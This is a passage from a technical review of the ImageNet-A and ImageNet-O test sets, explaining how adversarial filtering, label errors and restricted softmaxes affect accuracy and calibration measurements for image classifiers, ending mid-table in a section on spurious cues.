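Hendrycks and colleagues first picked 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake, like calling a Persian cat a candle, rather than a minor one, like mixing up two kinds of terrier. They left out rare classes, classes whose look has changed since 2012 (iPod), classes that are often backdrops (valley) and classes that tend to overlap (honeycomb and bee house).

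They then downloaded photographs for each class from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where people post and identify wildlife. The labels at this stage were whatever users had typed. ImageNet's own test images would not have been enough, because filtering would have left some classes with none.

Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the images using two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned one on ImageNet-A's 200 classes and left the other unchanged, using only the 200 of its 1,000 logits that matched those classes. Each network classified ten crops of every image. The researchers removed an image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the true class a probability above 15%.

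A few confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, dominated the remaining images, so a second filter limited each confusion to 15 occurrences. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the class list selected clear, correctly labelled images from the shortlist that showed only one class.

The ImageNet-A team downloaded 81,413 dragonfly images. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, or 11%, and the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452. Students chose 80 of those, though they could have chosen hundreds more. The final images are about one in a thousand of those downloaded, and accuracy on them doesn't measure how often a classifier fails on dragonfly photographs in general.

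The 15% rule limits only the probability of the true class, so an image could pass the filter whether the wrong answer had high or low confidence. The confidence of the mistakes in ImageNet-A therefore has to be measured. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the filter as also deleting low-confidence mistakes, but the original account contains no such rule.

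Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their students classify about 90% of ImageNet-A images correctly. Ordinary classifiers do about as well or better on regular ImageNet images of the same 200 classes. The students had studied the class list, so other people might do worse.

After looking at tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues describe several types of failure:

- Networks stretch a visual pattern too far, taking metal for a sundial or thin radiating lines for a harvestman (a long-legged arachnid).
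- They rely too much on colour and texture.
- They name something that usually accompanies the object, such as a hummingbird where there is only a feeder.
- Some predictions change erratically. Across different frames of one swimming alligator, the answers included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

These are impressions, without counts of how common each type is.

### ImageNet-O, where every answer is wrong

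Hendrycks and colleagues released a second set, ImageNet-O, alongside ImageNet-A. Its 2,000 photographs show things outside all 1,000 ImageNet classes, such as a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which has no class although triceratops does. To build the set, they took a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, removed the usual 1,000, and kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those 1,000 with high confidence. Unlike ImageNet-A's filter, this one acted directly on confidence. They then selected clear images by hand.

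No answer on ImageNet-O can be right, so accuracy is zero and the signed gap equals the mean confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues instead mix these images with ordinary ones and test whether low confidence identifies the ImageNet-O images. A ResNet-50 got an area under the precision-recall curve of 16.2%, while random scores would get about 16.7%.

They also warn that the test becomes trivial for a model trained on the larger ImageNet, because it has already seen these objects labeled with their own names. The test is therefore unsuitable for many large pretrained models, and it may also be unsuitable for any model trained on images from the open web.

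### How selection alone creates overconfidence

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 images, always with a confidence of 0.8, and gets 8,000 right. It is perfectly calibrated. Now keep only the 2,000 images it got wrong. Its confidence on them is still 0.8 and its accuracy is zero, so its signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) is 0.8, even though the model hasn't changed. On the 8,000 discarded images, its accuracy is 100% and its gap is −0.2, so it would look underconfident if tested on those alone.

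A second model with the same confidence and the same overall accuracy can get very different scores on the 2,000 kept images, depending on how far its errors coincide with the first model's:

| Model | Errors on all 10,000 images | Errors on the 2,000 kept images | Accuracy on the kept images | Signed gap on the kept images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, used as the filter | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0% | 0.8 |
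| Second model, errors independent of the first's | 2,000 | 400 | 80% | 0 |
| Second model, wrong on half of the kept images | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.3 |

All three rows describe equally good models on the full set of images. Real models vary their confidence from image to image, which adds a second influence. If r is the share of the kept images that a model gets wrong, and c̄ is its mean confidence on them, then

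$$\text{signed gap} = \bar{c} - (1 - r) = r - (1 - \bar{c})$$

The term 1 − c̄ is the error rate implied by the model's confidence. A calibration score on ImageNet-A therefore depends on both how many of ResNet-50's mistakes the tested model repeats and how much its confidence drops on these images. A model can have a small gap because it makes different mistakes or because its confidence is suitably low, and the gap alone doesn't show which. For ResNet-50, the filtering network, r is 1, so its gap equals its mean confidence and is positive however low that confidence is.

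Fog and blur are visible in an image, so a model can respond to them. The ImageNet-A filter instead compared predictions with the true labels, which a model doesn't have at test time. Some of what makes these images hard may be visible, such as clutter or a tiny object, but a model cannot detect that an image was included because a similar network failed on it.

The size of the effect depends on how much models' errors overlap, and for similar networks they overlap almost completely. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it scored only 2.17% on ImageNet-A. If errors depended mostly on chance in a particular training run, the new network would have classified many of the images correctly. The set therefore exposes weaknesses that networks of this type share. A large calibration gap on it is evidence of a problem, but the size of the gap does not show how overconfident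 the model would be on unfiltered photographs.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The sharpest criticism of adversarial filtering comes from research on language models, where the practice is older. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) note that any model that makes errors would fail a test consisting only of those errors, and that a new model can do well on a filtered test either by making fewer errors than the filtering model or by making different ones. In the table above, the second model with independent errors makes 2,000 mistakes, but 1,600 of them are on images the filter removed, so they don't count. Bowman and Dahl worry that this rewards models for being different without being better. They also object that a filtered test no longer tests any skill the filtering model has mastered, although a later model might lack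 it.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested these worries with 18 language models and four datasets. Their filter repeatedly trains simple classifiers on a language model's features and discards the examples that the classifiers mostly get right. They ran it with each of the 18 models. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly all the models. On one dataset about whether a sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

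The rankings, however, changed with the choice of filter. When a model was tested on examples filtered using that same pretrained model, it typically fell several places and never rose. Filtering also favoured examples on which human annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues offer the milder explanation that scores on the hardest subsets are so close that a few examples can change the order of the models. They recommend testing many models and not judging a set's difficulty by the model that filtered it. They measured only accuracy, so the extension to calibration rests on the arithmetic above.

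There is a reasonable case that adversarially built tests are hard for models in general, not only for the model used to build them. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) presents a language test that people wrote to fool a model, and defends it as a challenge "even for as yet undiscovered models and architectures". Phang and colleagues confirm part of this, since the tests they examined did get harder for models generally. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same argument for images, reporting that ImageNet-A lowers the accuracy of every family of network they tried, including transformers, which had no part in the filtering. They also point out that language researchers usually remove only the easiest examples, whereas ImageNet-A keeps only the hardest. This stronger selection, though, should if anything make the identity of the filtering model matter more.

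A later image test shows how much the choice of filtering model can affect scores. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) collected 10,980 images from seven existing test sets, keeping only those that one CLIP model got wrong at every one of 324 zoom settings. That CLIP model scores 1.86% on the result. AlexNet scores 7.34%, although it is about 19 points behind CLIP on ordinary ImageNet, so its higher score here is not evidence that it recognizes images better. A ResNet-50 scores 14.74%, and the best network, a large EfficientNet, scores 39.00%. On ImageNet-A, where ResNet-50 was the filter, CLIP scores far higher than ResNet-50.

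Calibration on ImageNet-A is therefore not a fair way to compare ResNet-50 and its close relatives with other models. Comparisons among models not used in the filtering are easier to defend, but a smaller calibration gap may still only mean that a model's errors are less like ResNet-50's. Reporting accuracy alongside the gap helps, and so would testing the same models on a set filtered with a different network.

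### What happens when the softmax covers only 200 classes

Discarding the logits of the other 800 ImageNet classes before the softmax, as Minderer and colleagues did for ImageNet-A, is the same as dividing each remaining probability by the total that the 200 classes held:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{j \in \text{200 classes}} p_j}$$

If a model gave its answer a probability of 0.3 and the 200 classes held 0.4 in total, the new confidence is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The confidence rises even though the image and the network haven't changed. If the answer is wrong, it may now count as a confident error, even though its probability on the full list of classes was far below the threshold.

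Restricting the output to the 200 classes can also change the network's answer. Li and colleagues show a photograph of a lynx that a ResNeXt-50 labelled "park bench" with a confidence of 0.728. "Park bench" is not one of the 200 classes, so after the restriction the answer has to be a different class. All the other classes together held 0.272, so the probability of each remaining class grows by a factor of at least about 3.7. A class with 0.1 would end up with 0.37 or more. The network's confidence may well fall, even though the probability of every remaining class has gone up. In another of their examples, the network labelled a stingray "volcano" with a confidence of 0.878. "Volcano" is one of the 200 classes, so this error remains, with a confidence of at least 0.878.

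Comparing confidence on ImageNet-A with confidence on ordinary images is fair only if the ordinary images come from the same 200 classes and the softmax covers the same 200 logits. Otherwise, part of the difference in confidence comes from the number of classes in the softmax.

### Small objects and cluttered scenes

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the images by their effect on a network, which does not explain why the images are difficult. Li and colleagues suspected the backgrounds, which they found to be larger, more cluttered and more unusual than those in ordinary ImageNet photographs. For example, some stingrays lie on the shore, and some foxes fill only a small part of the frame. Li and colleagues also mapped the regions that most influenced a ResNeXt-50 on 100 random images. In about 70% of the errors, those regions did not overlap the object.

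They then had ten volunteers draw a box around the object in every image, and ran the networks on the cropped pictures. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.17%, but it had been used to filter the images and so started at zero, where no change to the images could lower its accuracy. An EfficientNet-B7 that had also trained on artificially perturbed images provides better evidence, because it had no part in the filtering. Its accuracy rose from 44.73% to 59.63%.

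Cropping an image removes the background but also enlarges the object when the network resizes its input. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by size and kept each object at roughly its original scale. ResNet-50 then reached 16.94% accuracy, a gain they attribute mainly to removing the background. They attribute the remaining 8 points to the larger object. Doubling the scale raised accuracy to 27.03%. Small objects gained most, with accuracy on 868 of the smallest rising from 7.60% to 27.53%.

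Taesiri and colleagues got a similar result without boxes by enlarging each ImageNet-A image and keeping only the centre, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. The objects tend to be in the middle, so part of the apparent improvement in recognition on this set may come from a bias toward the centre.

Taesiri and colleagues also counted an image as solved if a network classified any of 324 zoomed versions correctly. ResNet-50 reached 66.68% by this measure and CLIP reached 98.45%. But with 324 attempts and 200 classes, random guessing would also solve most or all of the images, and Taesiri and colleagues put the random baseline at 100%. The version with 36 selected crops is more informative because its random baseline is 18%. ResNet-50 reached 55.68% on that version and CLIP reached 97.16%.

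CLIP's accuracy fell when Taesiri and colleagues zoomed in on the centre of the image, and also when they zoomed out from the standard scale. Clutter and small objects therefore explain many failures of networks trained on ImageNet alone, but they explain CLIP's failures less well.

One of their experiments bears on confidence, though they did not present it that way. A ViT classified many enlarged crops of an image, and the class with the highest probability in any crop became its final answer. This raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 9.64% to 24.69%, while averaging over the crops gave only 14.29%. On ordinary ImageNet, taking the most confident crop lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. So for some ImageNet-A images, the network gave the right class a higher probability in one crop than it gave any wrong class in any crop. This suggests that some errors on the whole image come from relying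 on the wrong region, and that confidence still carries some information once the object fills the frame. Neither cropping study measured calibration before and after, so it is unknown how much of the overconfidence cropping would remove.

Some images remain hard even after cropping. Li and colleagues also built a set of 3,286 cropped images, again removing any that ResNet-50 could recognise once cropped. Two trained people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600, while the best network scored 49.57% on the full set. So something about the objects themselves, such as their pose or partial concealment, makes them hard to recognise.

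### Second objects and wrong labels

Some apparent errors come from mislabelled or ambiguous images. While cropping, the volunteers removed 127 images that showed objects from several categories or that they could not recognise even when they knew the label. One image labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, and another labelled "cucumber" showed a pair of eyeshades. An image of a pug with a basketball could reasonably be given either label, but only one counts as correct.

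Filtering concentrates mislabeled images. If 1% of the 81,413 dragonfly images had shown something else, nearly all of those 814 would have survived the filter, because even a correct prediction would not have matched the label. They would then have made up about 9% of the 8,925 images that remained, and removing them would have depended on the students who checked the images by hand. ImageNet-Hard also had this problem. Even after students had reviewed its doubtful images and removed 2,280 of them, Taesiri and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

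The newest estimate for ImageNet-A comes from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), for which trained annotators relabeled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The paper found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the images show more than one ImageNet class, and 3.8% show none.

To estimate errors in other test sets without relabelling them, they used two strong models whose mistakes tend to differ, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a large version of SigLIP 2. When these two agree on a label, they are usually right. On relabelled ImageNet images from the 200 classes, their shared answer was wrong only 2.57% of the time. On ImageNet-A they agreed on 3,541 images, and their shared answer contradicted the official label in 14.80% of them. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to bad labels:

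$$(0.1480 - 0.0257) \times 3{,}541 \approx 433$$

That is 5.8% of the 7,500 images. They call it a lower bound because it ignores the images on which the models disagree. But the estimate assumes that the two models are as reliable when they agree on ImageNet-A as when they agree on ImageNet, which is doubtful for images that people selected because they mislead networks. If the same background misleads both models, the method counts their shared mistake as a bad label. The corrected ImageNet labels also accept any object in the picture, while ImageNet-A accepts only one, so some of the 433 labels may be incomplete rather than wrong. The true number could be lower or higher, but it is probably not negligible.

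When calibration is measured, a wrong label makes a correct, confident answer count as a confident error. This has little effect on the score of a network with 5% accuracy. But a model with 85% accuracy makes 1,125 apparent errors on ImageNet-A, and if it correctly identifies the object in all 433 mislabeled images, 38% of those apparent errors are correct answers. Many of these answers would probably have high confidence, because two strong models already agree on these images.

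## How large pretrained models perform on ImageNet-A

The largest pretrained models now classify more than 90% of ImageNet-A images correctly. There is much less evidence on model confidence, and nearly all of it comes from smaller models with far lower accuracy.

### Accuracy from 2% to 93%

Hendrycks and colleagues reported 2.17% for a newly trained ResNet-50 and 28.2% for DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone. The highest zero-shot accuracy so far appears to be 93.2%, which Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-ViE*, reported in August 2026 for an image-text model built at Meta. That is 0.6 points more than Perception Encoder, an earlier Meta model, achieved. The figures for the strongest encoders are:

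| Encoder | How it classifies | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | Linear probe | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | Linear probe | 89.1% | 84.6% |
| DINOv3 | Linear probe | 88.4% | 86.9% |
| Perception Encoder | Linear probe | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| ViT-22B | Zero-shot | 85.9% | 90.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | Zero-shot | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder | Zero-shot | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| MoE-ViE | Zero-shot | 85.1% | 93.2% |

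Google's ViT-22B has 22 billion parameters and was trained on labelled images. Its zero-shot version adds a text encoder. Perception Encoder and Google's SigLIP 2 were trained on images with captions. Meta's DINOv3 was trained without labels or captions, and scores 5.2 points higher on ImageNet-A than its predecessor, DINOv2.

The three encoders that appear twice all do better on ImageNet-A zero-shot than with a linear probe trained on ImageNet. The probe raises their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by about 4 points but lowers it on ImageNet-A by between 3.6 and 6.3 points. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because ViT-22B's probe followed a slightly different protocol from the others, and SigLIP 2's used larger images than its zero-shot test, which should if anything have helped the probe. The probe probably learns which features go with each class in ImageNet's training photographs,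 including some that mislead it on ImageNet-A.

Training on web-scale data doesn't guarantee a high score. Zhang and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on 12.8 billion samples of captioned images, and it got 27.8% on ImageNet-A, slightly less than DeiT-base. This model cuts each image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels. A larger model with 16-pixel squares got 72.4%, although the two were only 12 points apart on ordinary ImageNet. Smaller squares keep more detail, which should help on a test set with so many small objects, but the larger model's size may also explain some of its advantage.

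Training a model for one kind of robustness does not guarantee high accuracy on ImageNet-A. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 vision-language models in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*. Their classification tests measured accuracy but not confidence, and SigLIP 2 did best in nearly all of them. Versions of CLIP fine-tuned to withstand small, deliberate pixel changes scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, lower than standard CLIP.

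Wrong labels may account for most of the remaining errors at 93.2% accuracy. MoE-ViE's predictions differ from the official labels on 510 of the 7,500 images, and Volkov and colleagues estimated that 433 of the labels are wrong. If MoE-ViE classifies all 433 of those images correctly, only 77 of the 510 differences are real mistakes. This is the most favourable case, because the estimate is uncertain and a model's prediction can match a wrong label. Even so, a lead of half a percentage point at this accuracy probably means little.

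None of these accuracy figures comes with a measure of confidence. High accuracy limits overconfidence, because mean confidence cannot exceed 1, so the signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) cannot exceed the error rate. For MoE-ViE the limit is 0.068. The model could still be 99% confident in every mistake and have a small signed gap. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a very accurate model's errors have low confidence.

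### Six networks, three of them underconfident

Hekler and colleagues measured the calibration of six networks on ordinary ImageNet images, 95 corrupted versions of them, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. Three of the networks, ResNet-50, ViT and Swin Transformer, are older designs. The other three, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, date from 2022 and 2023. BEiT and EVA are first trained to fill in hidden parts of images, then trained on labels. All six networks are small or mid-sized, with roughly 20 to 90 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for DINOv3.

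On clean images, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. All three newer networks were underconfident, whereas the older ones tended to be overconfident. Minderer and colleagues, by contrast, had found that newer networks were both more accurate and better calibrated.

Corruption lowered the accuracy of all six networks. As it grew more severe, ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones. On ImageNetV2, the older networks' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher than on clean images, and the newer networks' was 0.022 to 0.037 lower. On ImageNet-A, ECE rose sharply for the older networks but stayed about the same for the newer ones, with a slight fall for ConvNeXt. ResNet-50's ImageNet-A result is a poor basis for comparing it with the others, because the images were selected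 using networks of its type.

Initial underconfidence can hide a lag in confidence here, just as it can under corruption. Let g be a network's signed gap on clean images, and let d be the fall in its accuracy minus the fall in its confidence when the images get harder. The new signed gap is

$$g' = g + d$$

If ConvNeXt's clean ECE comes entirely from underconfidence, its g is −0.094. Its confidence can then fall by up to 18.8 points less than its accuracy (d between 0 and 0.188) without making ConvNeXt look worse calibrated, because the gap is no larger in absolute value. An overconfident network starts with a positive g, so any positive d adds to its calibration error.

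Hekler and colleagues also plotted accuracy against confidence, which shows whether each network was overconfident or underconfident. The older networks became extremely overconfident as the shifts grew. BEiT and EVA ended up roughly calibrated or slightly overconfident, and ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even on ImageNet-A. The newer networks also had a smaller d, so their initial underconfidence is only part of the explanation. Some of the difference in d may come from how the images were selected, which favours networks whose mistakes differ from ResNet-50's.

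ConvNeXt's answers on ImageNet-A were right more often than its confidence implied, so hard natural photographs don't always make classifiers overconfident. The model still made many mistakes, and a calibration average doesn't show how confident it was in them.

### What might cause the underconfidence

Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) and regularisation as possible causes, but did not test them, noting that separating them would take many large training runs. They lean towards pretraining, partly because ConvNeXt and BEiT returned to the usual pattern when fine-tuned on photographs of skin lesions, with ECE rising as corruption increased the error rate.

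That experiment is hard to treat as evidence that pretraining is the cause, though, because the networks started from the same pretrained weights, and only the final training and the kind of image changed. The original ViT was also pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, with about 22,000 classes, yet it behaved like the older networks. The details of the final training seem at least as plausible a cause, especially since Minderer and colleagues had already traced one family's underconfidence to label smoothing.

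### Temperature scaling made ConvNeXt and EVA worse

Hekler and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on a tenth of the ImageNet validation set. On the remaining images, it reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. But on ImageNet-A, the same temperatures increased the ECEs of ConvNeXt and EVA.

The correction made EVA's calibration worse even under milder shifts. It raised EVA's ECE on ImageNetV2, and on corrupted images it raised it by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. Three more flexible correction methods had the same problem. ResNet-50 and ViT improved on both natural sets, though less on ImageNet-A. Swin's ECE hardly changed on any set, as would happen if its fitted temperature were close to 1. Even after the correction made calibration worse, the newer networks had lower ECEs than the older ones.

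Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt for applications that need reliable confidence, because temperature scaling fixes its calibration on ordinary images and, they argue, the model holds up well under distribution shift. Both claims have support, but a user can't get both benefits in full on ImageNet-A. The correction for ordinary images raises the model's confidence, which also makes its mistakes on hard images more confident.

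### CLIP's calibration depends on its training data

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 83 CLIP models, 51 zero-shot and 32 fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 127 other ImageNet classifiers. The others included networks trained on ImageNet alone, self-supervised networks and networks pretrained on larger collections. The study measured ECE and negative log-likelihood on ordinary ImageNet and several distribution-shifted test sets, including ImageNet-A.

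The zero-shot CLIP models were trained on 80 million to 2 billion image-caption pairs, either from OpenAI's own data or from LAION, an open collection gathered from the web. On plots of calibration against accuracy, models from the two sources tended to fall in separate regions. LAION models with similar accuracy could still differ in calibration if they were trained on different subsets. Models trained on the 80-million-pair subset were much worse calibrated than standard ImageNet classifiers.

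This qualifies the earlier finding by Minderer and colleagues that zero-shot CLIP is well calibrated for its accuracy, and it fits the very high ECEs that Levine and colleagues found for small reproductions of CLIP. Tu and colleagues point out that the earlier finding rested mainly on models trained on OpenAI's data. An ECE for "CLIP" on ImageNet-A is therefore of little use unless the training set is named.

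Tu and colleagues tested five of OpenAI's models with a single caption template instead of the usual 80. Accuracy generally fell, but calibration error on ImageNetV2 was lower. Two studies of the same network can therefore report different calibration errors if they use different caption templates.

Temperature scaling made the CLIP models much more similar in calibration. Tu and colleagues fitted it on half of the ImageNet validation images and applied it to the other half and to the shifted sets. After this correction, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images. On ImageNet-A, the correction lowered the calibration errors of the CLIP models but did not clearly lower those of the other models.

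Before temperature scaling, fine-tuned CLIP models tended to have both higher accuracy and lower calibration error than zero-shot ones. After it, zero-shot models were better calibrated than fine-tuned models of similar accuracy.

### Why the two studies disagree

Fitting a temperature on clean images made ConvNeXt and EVA worse calibrated on ImageNet-A but made CLIP better calibrated. The most likely reason is that it shifted their confidence in opposite directions, as it seems to have done on corrupted images. The fitted temperature lowers the confidence of models that are overconfident on clean images, which usually helps on harder images too, but it raises the confidence of models that are underconfident on clean images, even on harder images where their confidence was already about right.

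If an underconfident model has a signed gap of −0.09 on clean images and 0 on ImageNet-A, a correction that adds 0.09 to its mean confidence on both sets removes the gap on clean images but creates one of 0.09 on ImageNet-A. If an overconfident model has gaps of 0.05 on clean images and 0.12 on ImageNet-A, lowering its mean confidence by 0.05 on both sets reduces the gaps to 0 and 0.07. In practice, the same temperature changes mean confidence by different amounts on different sets, but in the same direction.

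The results for ResNet-50 and ViT fit this explanation, since both were overconfident and both improved on ImageNet-A. The evidence for CLIP is indirect, because Tu and colleagues report neither the fitted temperatures nor the signed gaps. But Levine and colleagues found that the best temperatures for two CLIP models were well above 1, and *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* found CLIP overconfident on ImageNet.

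The unclear result for the other 127 classifiers is also unsurprising if some were overconfident and others underconfident. These classifiers included ConvNeXt networks, while Hekler and colleagues tested no CLIP models, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Comparing each model's fitted temperature with the change in its ECE across all 210 models would be a direct test.

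*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, does report the temperatures. Its two networks were underconfident on images from their original dataset and got temperatures between 0.746 and 0.820. On X-rays from a different dataset, the correction sometimes improved ECE and sometimes worsened it, but it consistently raised confidence on wrong answers. This rise is unavoidable because a temperature below 1 raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike. In a two-class task, for example, a temperature of 0.746 turns a confidence of 0.70 into 0.76. ECE can still improve if most answers are right, so it can hide that the errors have become more confident.

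### How many confident errors remain

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, provide recent figures for a mid-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16. Its zero-shot results were:

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.74% | 1.96% |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.86% | 3.14% |
| ImageNet-R | 73.97% | 3.54% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 46.10% | 4.87% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.83% | 8.33% |

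In the last two rows, CLIP is about equally accurate on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, but its ECE is 1.7 times as high on ImageNet-A. Lower accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain the poorer calibration. Part of the difference may come from ImageNet-A having only 200 classes, while ImageNet-Sketch has all 1,000, because a shorter class list raises confidence.

Even so, an ECE of 8.33% is moderate for images selected because a classifier failed on them. It puts CLIP's mean confidence somewhere between 39.5% and 56.2%. It also limits the number of confident errors, taking 0.9 as the threshold. Let q be the share of all images on which CLIP has a confidence of at least 0.9, and e the share on which it has that confidence and is wrong. A calibrated model would get at most a tenth of those answers wrong, or 0.1q. ECE includes any excess, provided that one of its bins starts at 0.9, so e − 0.1q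 is at most 0.0833. And q cannot be larger than e plus the share of all correct answers, 0.4783. Together these give

$$e \le \frac{0.0833 + 0.1 \times 0.4783}{0.9} \approx 0.146$$

At most about 1,090 of CLIP's 3,913 errors (28%) have a confidence of 0.9 or higher. The true number is probably well below this, because the limit assumes that CLIP has a confidence of at least 0.9 in every correct answer.

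Nobody appears to have published an ECE on ImageNet-A for Perception Encoder, SigLIP 2, DINOv3 or MoE-ViE. MoE-ViE makes 510 apparent errors on the dataset, so at most 510 can be confident errors, but its confidence in those answers is unknown.

### Fewer errors, made with more confidence

Jiang and colleagues also show that accuracy can improve while confidence gets less reliable. They tested five methods that adapt CLIP during use, with no labels, for example by adjusting the text vectors for each new image or by storing features from earlier ones. All five raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, and all five also raised ECE. For four of the methods, they also looked separately at the images on which the adapted model gave the same answer as before:

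| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Images with the same answer | Rise in mean confidence on those images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 47.83% | 8.33% | – | – |
| TDA | 49.03% | 15.21% | 89.9% | 8.8 points |
| TPT | 52.01% | 16.74% | 82.9% | 12.9 points |
| DPE | 58.05% | 35.26% | 61.2% | 29.5 points |
| TPS | 58.27% | 34.29% | 65.9% | 29.7 points |

DPE makes about 770 fewer errors than zero-shot CLIP, but it still gets 42% of the images wrong, and its mean confidence is about 93% if its ECE comes entirely from overconfidence. On the images where DPE kept CLIP's answer, accuracy stayed the same while mean confidence rose by almost 30 points. CLIP's mistakes on those images remain, and many of them probably now have high confidence.

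On these images, ECE rose by less than mean confidence did. For DPE, ECE rose by 19.2 points. Zero-shot CLIP was probably underconfident on some of the images, so part of the added confidence did not increase calibration error. Similarly, ConvNeXt's initial underconfidence offset some of the effect of the shift.

Temperature scaling fitted on the original task lowered ECE on ImageNet-A for all five adaptation methods, as expected for overconfident models. DPE's ECE fell from 35.26% to 23.74%. But on ImageNet-R, the same scaling raised TDA's ECE from 1.50% to 10.95%, presumably because TDA was already close to calibrated there and the correction lowered its confidence too far.

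Jiang and colleagues then tried correcting each image's prediction separately. Where adaptation has made a prediction sharper than zero-shot CLIP's, the correction raises the temperature until the probabilities are equally spread out. This doesn't change any answers, so DPE kept its accuracy of 58.05% on ImageNet-A. Its ECE fell to 11.09%, so most of its miscalibration wasn't needed for the higher accuracy.

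## Errors caused by backgrounds and textures

Models fail on ImageNet-A for many reasons, so it is hard to tell what caused a particular confident error. Other tests isolate one cause by changing an object's background or surface, or by using pictures that leave the object out. Most of these studies report only accuracy, but a few also compare a model's predicted probabilities on misleading images with those on genuine ones.

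### What makes a cue spurious

A spurious cue is a feature that appears with a class in the training data but does not make an object a member of that class. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) defines the term more exactly. A feature, such as a bird feeder, is correlated with a class if it often appears alongside objects of that class but also appears without them. A correlated feature becomes spurious when a classifier uses it as evidence for the class, and harmful when it is enough on its own to make the classifier predict the class.

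Image classifiers can predict an absent object because something associated with it is in the picture. Several ImageNet classifiers label photographs of empty hummingbird feeders "hummingbird". They may do so even when a bee is clearly visible on the feeder, although ImageNet has a class for bees. But surroundings can also help a classifier identify an object correctly. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) give the example of a dog that is almost impossible to identify without its owners in the picture. They also show a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow wrongly suggests a snow leopard. Ignoring all backgrounds would make the cheetah easier to classify correctly, but it would lead the classifier to misidentify the dog.

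Ordinary calibration tests can miss a harmful cue. In ImageNet's training set, hummingbird feeders appear only in hummingbird photographs, and about 15% of those photographs clearly show one. A network that gives "hummingbird" a probability near 1 whenever a feeder is present is therefore well calibrated on images like those in the training set. On photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, the same network has an accuracy of zero and a signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) near 1.

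A visible object may only slightly lower a network's confidence in a wrong class suggested by the background. Suppose a feeder raises the logit for "hummingbird" to 5 above the logit for "bee", and a bee in the picture reduces the difference by 2. With only these two classes, the confidence in "hummingbird" is 0.993 for the empty feeder and 0.953 for the feeder with the bee, so both are confident errors at a threshold of 0.9.

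### Photographs that contain only the cue

To find harmful cues, Neuhaus and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberate pixel changes. Such networks have a useful property: changing an image to excite one of their internal features produces a recognisable picture instead of noise. For each class, the researchers used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which the network's features vary across the training images. This splits the class's logit into a sum:

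$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

Each α is the contribution of one component, which might respond to feeders or to red flowers. A researcher inspected ten components per class, and a second person checked those marked as spurious. They agreed on 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained the cue without the object, such as graffiti without a freight car or eucalyptus leaves without a koala. Their test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 such photographs for each of 100 classes. Two people confirmed that each image showed the cue and not the object. The researchers kept only images for which at least two of four networks predicted the wrong class, so the set, like ImageNet-A, overstates how often those networks, and probably closely related ones, fail.

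A small extra test avoids this problem. The researchers collected ten cue-only images for each of three classes without using any model to select them, and they report the mean probability that the robust ResNet-50 gave to the class. That mean includes the images on which the network was not misled. If a class does not win, its probability cannot exceed 0.5, which makes it possible to work out a minimum for the mean confidence on the misled images alone:

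| Cue and wrongly predicted class | Images misled, out of 10 | Mean probability of the class, all 10 images | Minimum mean confidence on misled images |
|---|---|---|---|
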